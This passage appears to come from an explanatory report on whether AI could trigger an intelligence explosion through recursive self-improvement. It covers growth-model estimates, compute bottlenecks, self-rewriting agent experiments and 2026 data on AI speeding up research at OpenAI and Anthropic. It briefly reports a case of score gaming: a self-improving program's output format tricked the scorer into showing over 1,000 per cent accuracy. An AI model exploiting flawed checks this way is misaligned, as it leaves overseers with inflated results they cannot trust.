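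Physical limits are another of Thorstad's reasons for doubt. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and it is hard to supply more power to a chip without overheating it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, replies in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI could improve a great deal through better software on existing chips. The report finds that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, which would mean a returns ratio above one.

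The evidence for this is still weak. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several estimates of the returns ratio, including one for chess by Erdil and colleagues and two by Ho and Whitfill.

| Evidence | Returns ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
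| Davidson and Houlden, AI software in general | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

All but one of the central estimates are above one, but only the range for language models leaves out values below it.

Davidson and Houlden arrived at 1.2 after five adjustments. They started with 1.4, an estimate for computer vision, and doubled it because more efficient training also makes AI more capable. They raised the result to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run, then reduced it to 3 because laboratories would no longer have a growing supply of computing power for experiments. They lowered it to 1.7 because researchers had been able to work with ever larger hardware, and subtracted 0.5 because returns will probably get worse by 2030. Each step is reasonable, but without the doubling for capability, the same steps would have given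 about 0.6.

The evidence also constrains the ratio of λ to β much more than it constrains either value alone. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 for λ but know of no good evidence for it. The choice of λ affects how fast growth accelerates. If the ratio is 1.2, λ − β is 0.05 when λ is 0.3 and about 0.17 when λ is 1.

Their simulations combine these estimates with the limits on software and an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times when AI takes over research. They give a probability of about 60 per cent that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress within one year, and about 20 per cent that it would make more than ten years' worth. Getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took roughly three years.

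Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power produce much smaller increases in intelligence. Chess programs, for example, have used exponentially more computing power over time, but their Elo ratings have risen only linearly. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so the programs' improvement is exponential when measured by odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

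This question does not arise in the growth model, which requires only that the amount of research labour grow. But the model assumes that enough artificial researchers can make up for any lack of ability. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

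### The last human tasks

In the model, human level is the point at which AI can do every task in AI research. Until then, people have to do the remaining tasks, and their share of the work limits how fast the research can go. If a project takes ten weeks and AI can do nine weeks of the work instantly, the project still takes a week. Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to algorithms. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can be sped up and the rest can't, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster.

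The limit is higher if some tasks can partly make up for others. For example, people might be slow to choose the best experiment, but AI might run so many that choosing well matters less. Tadepalli measures this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is zero if the tasks can't make up for each other at all. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and the laboratory has unlimited AI labour, research output can rise at most by a factor of

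1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

The value of 0.61 comes from a model of automation in the wider economy, so nobody knows whether it is right for AI research. These limits also mean that more research speeds up progress less than proportionally. If λ is 0.6, ten times as much research makes progress only about four times as fast.

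Even so, the table gives a good reason to expect a sharp change near human level. If σ is zero, raising the share of automated tasks from 90 to 99 per cent raises the limit by another factor of ten, as much as automating the first 90 per cent did. Most of the possible acceleration therefore comes when AI learns the last few tasks, even if AI improves steadily.

But "human level" has to mean the level of experts in AI research, as it did for a machine equal to its designers. Their skills include choosing what to work on and judging whether a result is real, but not unrelated abilities such as driving a car. An AI that was far better than people at almost all the work could still be held back by one remaining task.

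### Doing more tasks or doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that the standard model combines. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. Efficiency is how much of this work a given amount of computing power can do. He counts improvement on tasks AI can already do as efficiency, because he assumes that doing a task better is as useful as doing it with less computing power.

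AI research becomes self-sustaining only if AI improves in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks using almost no computing power, but the tasks left to humans still limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Suppose it employs 1,000 people and its computers can do the work of 4,000 more. Even if AI learns to do everything, the laboratory has at most 5,000 researchers' worth of labour, only five times as much as before. As ideas get harder to find, progress will slow again.

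Growth keeps accelerating with fixed computing power and human labour only if the returns ratio for efficiency and a similar ratio for capability both exceed one. In this model, people always have some research tasks left, but growth can still accelerate indefinitely if their share of the work shrinks fast enough. The threshold then depends on how quickly AI takes over the work, and AI never reaches human level at research as a whole.

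Tadepalli estimates the ratio for efficiency by comparing how quickly AI's efficiency improves with how quickly research grows. By his main figures, the amount of work AI can do with the same computing power multiplies by about 2.5 each year, and the number of researchers by about 2.4. This gives a ratio of 1.07, just above one.

Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research, so he estimates capability indirectly. He uses METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time, where length means how long a task takes a skilled person. He estimates how much of the work consists of long tasks from the 96 METR tasks whose lengths come from timing people's attempts. By this estimate, each time AI doubles the length of task it can manage, it becomes able to do about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. He attributes just under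 half of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more computing power. The resulting ratio for capability is 3.45.

He then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible values for each number. In 49 per cent of cases, both ratios were above one. Efficiency alone fell short in 37 per cent, capability alone in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

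He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it had the lower ratio in 80 per cent of cases. But this depends on very uncertain data. One of his sources implies that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. Another, which measures only the training improvements that work equally well at any scale, finds a gain of about 9 per cent a year. Used alone, the first source would give a ratio of about 1.4 and the second about 0.1. Finding out how quickly AI becomes more efficient would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether his conditions hold, more than learning all the other numbers together.

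The capability estimate may also be too high. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while much of AI research consists of deciding what the task should be. If AI takes over that kind of work more slowly than it learns to complete longer programming tasks, human researchers will limit progress for longer than Tadepalli's figures suggest.

His model can't easily represent an AI with better research judgement than any person. It would count such an AI only as more efficient at tasks people can already do, as if many ordinary researchers could achieve the same thing. He criticises this assumption using the example of Radford, though the assumption is more plausible for one task than for all of research. He also says the model isn't suitable for a world in which AI does all the research.

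### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs artificial researchers, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If a laboratory gained a million researchers but no extra computing power for experiments, most of them might have to wait to test their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study how far research labour can replace this computing power. Better researchers might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. They again use an elasticity of substitution, here between labour and computing power. If it is above one, labour can replace computing power well enough that a shortage of computing power doesn't limit growth. If it is below one, the supply of computing power eventually limits how much research can be done, however many researchers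 there are. For example, if the elasticity is one half and both are equally important at the start, unlimited labour can only double effective research while computing power stays fixed.

This changes the condition for acceleration. The table illustrates how much depends on the elasticity. It uses Davidson and Houlden's middle values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, though they chose these values for the middle row.

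| Elasticity between labour and computing power | Condition for acceleration | Time for each doubling, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Above one | λ is larger than β | 22% less than the last |
| Exactly one, with labour counting for half | λ/2 is larger than β | 3% less than the last |
| Below one | β is below zero | 19% more than the last |

In the last row, growth can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu point out that human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI. They find this fairly implausible, so an elasticity below one would probably rule out an intelligence explosion based on software alone.

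One estimate of the elasticity uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. If laboratories respond to such a change by using far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion as long as λ is larger than β.

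The other version counts experiments close to the size of the largest models. As those models grow, informative experiments need more computing power, so they have become more expensive even though computing power has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

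The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a serious problem for the second version, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The first version's estimate is also uncertain. It fell to 0.89, just below one, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently.

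Forethought responds to the general worry about limited computing power by arguing that better algorithms have reduced how much of it experiments need, so AI could keep finding ways to run more of them on the same computers. This works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. But if they use the better algorithms to build more capable models, and have to test their ideas on models close to the best ones, each useful experiment needs as much computing power as before. AI could still help by learning to predict from smaller experiments how a change would affect the largest models. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a laboratory that can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many. To keep growth accelerating, however, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from smaller experiments.

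A shortage of computing power can also slow research without ruling out acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly one and give labour half the weight. They imagine replacing each researcher with thirty equally able AI systems that think thirty times as fast as a person. This provides 900 times as much labour, but they calculate that software would improve only about fifteen times as fast. If computing power did not limit experiments, the same calculation would give a speed-up of about 230 times. Faster thinking contributes more than extra copies because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

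If the pessimistic version is right, an AI that matched experts at every research task would still speed up progress, but experiments would soon limit the pace. Further acceleration would need more chips and power stations, so the self-improvement loop would have to include the industries that build them.

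## How capable a program must be to improve itself

Growth models treat AI as a quantity of research labour, so they can't show how capable a program must be before it can improve itself. Evolution is one place to look for a lower limit, because it produced human intelligence without being intelligent.

Yudkowsky argues from the example of natural selection that Good set the condition for an intelligence explosion far too high. Natural selection has no foresight, no model of the world and no abstract ideas, and it can't write a paper on computer science, yet it produced human minds. A designer can therefore be far less intelligent than the thing it designs, if it can try enough designs.

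Simulating evolution is difficult because it requires testing so many designs. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that natural selection went through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before it produced humans. A computer that tested a billion designs a second would need about 32 trillion years to test 10³⁰ of them, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Programmers have written improved evolutionary algorithms that seem to work hundreds of times faster than a simple one. But these programs have designed things like radio antennas, and Yudkowsky thought in 2013 that they were far from being able to design even a spider's brain.

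Yudkowsky thinks an AI might not need to be much more intelligent than natural selection to improve itself because, unlike evolution, it could use each improvement in its search for the next one. It could be a worse designer than a human computer scientist but make up for this by trying many more changes, and still need far fewer attempts than evolution did.

Researchers regularly build programs that search more designs than any equally clever process before them, and none had started an intelligence explosion when Yudkowsky was writing. He applies Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If 50 such programs had failed, the rule would give the next one about a 2 per cent chance of success, but it would give about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the next 50 would succeed. The rule assumes we know nothing else about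 the subject, so these figures illustrate his reasoning and aren't a forecast.

He also describes the opposite possibility, that mice trying to redesign mice would do little better than chance. An optimising compiler, which rewrites other programs to make them run faster, can speed up its own code. But the faster compiler still makes the same changes, so running it on itself again gains nothing. If AI is like this, human researchers will have to do nearly all the work until it can do computer science about as well as they can. The threshold would then be near the level of an expert computer scientist.

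As an upper limit, Yudkowsky imagines an AI as capable as von Neumann that thinks very fast and explores many ideas in parallel. If this AI couldn't build a better one, people couldn't either. He puts the threshold somewhere between an improved compiler and this AI, though he says his estimate comes mostly from ignorance. A program in that range might be good at computer science and poor at much else, such as persuading people.

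### A language model that rewrites its own scaffold

Language models have since made it possible to test part of this range. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had models improve their own scaffold, the program that prompts a model and checks its output. The original scaffold took a piece of code and a way to score it, prompted the model for several better versions, and returned the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the scaffold its own code to improve. They scored each new scaffold by how well the programs it produced did on a test problem.

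The problem was to label new strings of ten ones and zeros according to whether the number of ones in certain secret positions was odd or even. A program had to work out the rule from example strings, some of which had the wrong label.

The average score rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3 per cent.

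GPT-3.5 had started with the higher score, 65 per cent against GPT-4's 61, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more complicated programs that ran out of time. The weaker model was slightly better at the task but much worse at improving the scaffold. Walsh drew the same distinction between doing a task and improving the system that does it.

GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. For example, it suggested making random replacements in a few lines of code. This did little harm to the short programs that solved the problem but damaged the longer code of the scaffold. In other runs, most new suggestions made things worse, so the best-scoring scaffold was one that returned its input unchanged, and improvement stopped.

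One scaffold that GPT-4 had developed on the strings also did better than the original on all five new problems that Zelikman and colleagues tried. On one, the score rose from 21 to 75 per cent, though on another it rose only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent.

The contrast between the models suggests that this loop requires some minimum ability, and that a model from early 2023 already had it. Three models are too few to show exactly where the minimum lies or how sharp it is. The minimum may also depend on the loop, which kept only one scaffold at a time and so couldn't undo a bad change. Zelikman and colleagues think a better scaffold and a larger budget might make up for some of a weaker model's limitations.

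### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that keeps its old versions. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the newer system tests its changes instead.

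The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model that never changes and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Another model reads records of that agent's failures and suggests one general improvement, which the agent makes to its own code. The new version then attempts ten programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, and the system tests promising versions on many more tasks.

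Zhang and colleagues used two sets of tasks. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix reported problems in real Python software, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved before and after 80 rounds. In the last column, the original agent made all the changes, even after better agents had been produced.

| Test | Original agent | Best agent | Best agent with a fixed improver |
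|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20% | 50% | 39% |
| Polyglot (50 tasks) | 14% | 38% | 28% |

The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to replace single passages instead of rewriting whole files, and to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

The last column allows a very rough estimate of the multiplication factor, k. On SWE-bench, the fixed improver gained 19 points, and letting the improved agents make changes raised the gain to 30. If each point of improvement led to k further points, the total gain would be 19/(1 − k), which makes k about 0.37. The same calculation for Polyglot gives about 0.42. These estimates could be quite inaccurate, because points on a test aren't equal steps in ability and the runs stopped after 80 rounds. But they suggest that most of the gain didn't depend on the agents becoming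 better at improving themselves.

The agents did become better at making new versions, however. In the full system, 51 per cent of the new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made every change.

The archive mattered even more. Without it, the SWE-bench score reached only 23 per cent. The archive let the system return to an older agent after a bad change, and the best agent's ancestors included versions that had scored worse than their own parents. The same model can therefore make steady progress or get stuck, depending on how people set up the search.

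Some of the improvements may also have worked with only one model. The best Polyglot agent developed while running on OpenAI's o3-mini. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on two Claude models, it scored only about one point higher than the original agent. The best SWE-bench agent transferred much better. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent.

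The gains quickly tapered off when the improver was held fixed. Nobody knows whether the full system would keep improving in a longer run, and a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The language model never changes, so its ability limits how much changes to the surrounding program can improve the system.

### Improving the part that makes improvements

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its instructions for working out what to improve, which people had written. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that makes improvements, and it can edit both. People still chose the tests and the rule for picking which versions to build on.

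On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the earlier system. They could also improve at tasks other than programming. Their test score for predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a reviewer that people had designed. Their score for writing the reward function used to train a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. With a fixed improver, the scores were 0 on the paper task and 0.21 on the robot task.

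The rise on paper review exaggerates the improvement, because the original agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format and part of the gain came from correcting this. The fixed improver's failure is still informative, since even that correction seems to have been too difficult for it in most runs.

Hyperagents also kept records of what they had tried. In one run, a new version of the reviewer approved 94 per cent of papers, and accuracy fell from 61 per cent in an earlier version to 52 per cent. The system recorded that its last change had gone too far and wrote stricter criteria for the next version.

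Zhang and colleagues tested whether hyperagents had become better at making improvements in general by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They took the improving part from earlier runs on papers and robots and kept it fixed. Starting from an agent that scored zero, it produced graders that scored 0.62 within 50 rounds. The original improving part typically made no progress. This is better evidence of recursive self-improvement than a rising score on one task, because what the system had learned about making improvements also helped on a new task.

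But the advantage of earlier experience didn't keep growing. In a longer experiment in which all the programs could keep changing, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 after 200 rounds and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. When the system started with a good grader designed by people, it raised the score from 0.67 to 0.70. Both results suggest that gains level off, or at least get much harder, as scores rise. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues say they haven't established self-accelerating improvement.

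Other successors change different parts of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

### Why self-improvement stalls

All these experiments relied on tests that people had supplied. Without such a test, a model has to judge its own work. In Self-Refine, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers. Progress tends to stop after a few rounds, according to Zhang and colleagues, the group that revived von Neumann's idea of a critical size. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that models without outside feedback couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it.

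One explanation for how a model can improve itself is the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well it judges answers and how well it produces them. Judging is often easier, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. The model can then improve by discarding the answers it judges to be bad and training on the rest.

Suppose that 30 of a model's 100 answers are right, 50 contain mistakes it can detect, and 20 contain mistakes it can't. After it discards the 50 it can tell are wrong, 30 of the remaining 50 are right. If training on these 50 makes the model answer in the same proportions, its accuracy doubles from 30 to 60 per cent. But the next round brings no gain, because the model can't detect any of the remaining mistakes.

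The model can keep improving only if it also gets better at judging its answers. If it learned to recognise half of its remaining mistakes each round, its accuracy would rise from 60 to 75 per cent and then to 86. So self-improvement without outside help depends on how much getting better at producing answers also makes the model better at judging them. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, is designed to improve both by developing the judges alongside the agents.

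A model that trains on its own unfiltered output can get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Models reproduce common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so rare ones gradually disappear. Suppose a fact appears in one in every 1,000 texts a model writes, and the next model learns from a random sample of 1,000 of them. The sample has a 37 per cent chance of missing the fact. If it does, later models that learn only from each other can't recover it.

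Zhang and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and others showing this loss of variety over successive generations of models. They also cite a finding by Dohmatob and others that even a very small share of model-generated text in the training data can stop a model from improving as the data grows. Model collapse is a separate problem from poor judgement, since it can happen even to a system that understands itself well.

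A program can avoid both problems on tasks that can be checked automatically. In Go and chess, the rules determine who won, so a program can play against itself and learn from the results without having to judge its own play. As *Hyperagents* notes, programs trained this way became much better than people, although people designed the learning algorithms and the programs didn't change them. Language models have similarly learned to solve harder problems by training on their own reasoning when it led to the correct answer.

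An automatic check also lets a program make up for low ability with more attempts. If one model finds a useful change in every 100 attempts and another in every 10,000, the weaker model needs 100 times as many tests to make the same progress. This is practical if each test takes a second but not if it takes a month. Natural selection is an extreme case, with almost no ability and an enormous number of tests. How capable a program must be therefore depends partly on how long it takes to test a change.

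The check also has to measure the right thing. In an early version of the Self-Taught Optimizer, a program returned its answers in an unexpected format, and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of over 1,000 per cent. A loop that selects for high scores will keep such mistakes and build on them.

Some parts of AI research have good automatic checks, such as how fast a program runs or how well a small model predicts text. But nobody can write a quick test for whether a research question is worth a year's work, and the only sure way to test a change to the largest models may be to train one. Self-improvement should therefore start earlier in the parts of AI research that have good automatic checks.

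### Whether a program has to understand itself

In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues suggest a different kind of threshold for self-improvement. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can introspect, by which they mean simulate its own operation and use the result to decide what to change. To do this, the system needs a usable description of itself.

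Zhang and colleagues start from a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. For any procedure f that turns one program into another and always finishes, the theorem guarantees that some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. A program can therefore print its own code without looking it up. Zhang and colleagues choose an f that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and produces a modified version. The theorem then gives a program that does all this to itself.

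They also prove that such a program can reach any other program through a finite series of changes. This shows that a better program is reachable, but not that the system could find it in a reasonable time, because most of the reachable programs would be useless. In one of the supporting proofs, the program accepts every change and goes through all possible texts in order. There are about 10³¹ possible strings of just 22 letters, more than the lower estimate of the number of organisms evolution has produced.

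Another theorem supports the paper's claim that introspection is necessary. A finite, self-contained program that can deliberately change every part of itself must contain a description of itself and a way to read that description. A third result is that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement. The paper avoids this problem by judging only what a program does within a limited number of steps, so a change that causes trouble later can still pass.

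These theorems are about formally defined programs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't guarantee better performance or show that current language models meet the conditions. The comparison with von Neumann's threshold is an analogy, and they leave open whether ability would change sharply or gradually as introspection improved.

An AI that trains a successor doesn't have to meet the theorem's conditions. The training program and data are in files outside the AI, so it isn't self-contained. It can improve those files, as its designers did, without understanding its own weights. It also doesn't need to be able to change every part of itself. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved considerably without changing its language model.

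Evolution supports part of the conjecture. DNA is a description that organisms copy, and without it improvements couldn't accumulate. But natural selection improved organisms without any simulation of them or any understanding of how their DNA worked. A process of improvement seems to need a way to preserve and change a design, which is much less demanding than introspection.

Zhang and colleagues could fairly reply that a system that depends on a laboratory for files and tests isn't improving itself independently. But the loop that has to sustain itself can include the laboratory.

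Self-knowledge could still make improvement easier, as the hyperagents' records of past changes did. A model that could predict how a change would affect it would need fewer tests. Zhang and colleagues review mixed evidence on whether language models can do this. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on examples of that behaviour. In others, models seemed to have no special access to their own workings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only fragments of introspection.

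### One threshold or many

The experiments don't point to a single level of ability at which programs start to improve themselves. GPT-4 could improve a scaffold, while GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't. With the same language model, the hyperagents' original improver made some progress on the robot task but usually none on paper review. Removing the archive nearly stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine from improving. So the ability a program needs varies with the task, the search method and the test.

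None of these minimums seems to be human level in the sense that matters for AI research. Zhang and colleagues say in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the models available to them hadn't yet matched the experts who design the best coding agents. Their system still produced a coding agent about as good as the best open-source one designed by people. This counts against the idea that programs can't improve themselves at all until they can do computer science as well as people.

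But making some improvements is easier than making improvements that keep leading to more. None of the experiments shows k staying above one, and none could test it for AI research as a whole, because the language models stayed the same.

The whole research process could still have one threshold even if every task has its own. Suppose that each improvement to an AI system leads on average to 0.4 further improvements in scaffolds, 0.3 in training programs and 0.2 in data. None of these loops can sustain itself alone, and their combined k is 0.9, so progress still dies out. If better automatic tests then raised the figure for training programs from 0.3 to 0.5, k would reach 1.1. AI research would pass its threshold because testing improved, without the AI reaching any particular level of intelligence.

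## How close present AI systems are

Anthropic and OpenAI, which both build leading language models, use each model to help build the next one. The model itself changes from round to round, unlike in the experiments on self-rewriting programs, where it stayed the same. Both companies published figures on this work in 2026, and in November an outside group reported on what it had seen inside Anthropic.

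### Speeding up code and finishing longer tasks

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Anthropic's best model fell short of that in May 2025, making the code about three times as fast, but its best model in April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast.

Speed is easy to check automatically. Code written for a test also probably has more room for improvement than the code that trains the largest models, which engineers have tuned for years. Still, AI beat experts at one real part of AI research well before it could match them at the rest.

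METR's tests cover a wider range of work and measure how long a task AI can complete. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. According to Tadepalli, the horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months.

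METR can no longer reliably measure the time horizons of the best models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its success rate would fall to 50 per cent only on tasks longer than those tested, so the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length than on the model's results. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to find skilled people to spend days on each one.

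The tasks are also tidier than most research, and OpenAI's records of its own work suggest how much difference this makes.

### What OpenAI's agents do at work

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system falls well short of a machine equal to its designers. People still set the priorities, and someone had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

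On 18 November, OpenAI released newer figures on how often its AI agents complete tasks successfully. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), their estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

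A curve like METR's, drawn through the two figures for each month, crosses 50 per cent at roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. With only two points per curve, the estimate is very crude, but it implies a doubling about every five months, in line with METR's trend. These horizons are much shorter than those on METR's tasks, where the best models reach around 16 hours or more, at least seven times as long. If horizons double every four to seven months, the gap between METR's tidy tasks and OpenAI's daily work corresponds to roughly 11 to 20 months of progress.

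OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents complete 60 per cent of routine tasks and 10 per cent of unusual ones. If routine tasks went from about a quarter of the delegated work to just over 70 per cent, the overall success rate would double from 23 to 46 per cent without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may instead give them harder work, in which case the figures understate the improvement.

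Success varied with the kind of work. Without help, agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, 35 per cent of those to launch a run, and 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that run trained models. The last figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's test, in which AI was far better than experts at speeding up code. However, the two results involve different companies and models, and also different work. An engineer changing a large working system has to know which other parts depend on the code being changed, while someone speeding up a small program only has to keep its results the same.

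Infobae reports that the average OpenAI researcher in October ran AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, this cost $2,400 a day per researcher, or about $420 for each agent's working day, which is probably much less than a researcher costs. But running time doesn't measure useful work, and someone has to read what the agents produce.

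### Whether Anthropic's research has sped up

Anthropic keeps an index of the share of its AI R&D that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index's accuracy depends on the accuracy of their ratings.

People can get very different forecasts from these two numbers. If the share rises by another 25 points every six months, it will reach about half in February 2027 and 100 per cent a year later. But if the ratio of Claude-led work to other work keeps growing by the same factor, the share will pass 90 per cent by February 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd's forecast is between the two. His extrapolation, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could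 be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

A laboratory could also hand a quarter of its work to AI without advancing any faster, for instance if that work mattered little. Anthropic was more cautious about speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public risk report from August as saying that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, though the true figure might be higher. In September, the technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 still found no sustained doubling of the pace of research that Anthropic could attribute to AI.

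METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

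The clearest published evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Models that Anthropic had not released affect this result, and thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

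The table brings the estimates together. They measure somewhat different things, so they needn't agree.

| Estimate | Speed-up | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 | Anthropic's overall judgement |
| Private version of the same report | Just below 2 | Anthropic's central estimate |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 | One leading indicator |
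| Technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Test scores, without the newest models |
| METR, November | 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) | Test scores, including unreleased models |
| Anthropic staff, October | About 12 | Informal polls on their own productivity |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. In an earlier survey, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed from gains in value. A researcher who uses AI to draw twelve charts in the time one used to take draws charts twelve times as fast, but may have needed only one of them.

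The polls could still be roughly right. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, if researchers were really 12 times as productive but had no more computing power for experiments, software would improve only about 2.1 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate, though the match may be a coincidence.

METR may have overestimated the acceleration, since the tests favour tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again very recently. Outsiders can't judge these possibilities well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Salvaggio (2026) notes that the report came out just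 before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and describes it as commissioned by the company. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic invited METR, which takes no payment for its work but accepts access to AI models from companies.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

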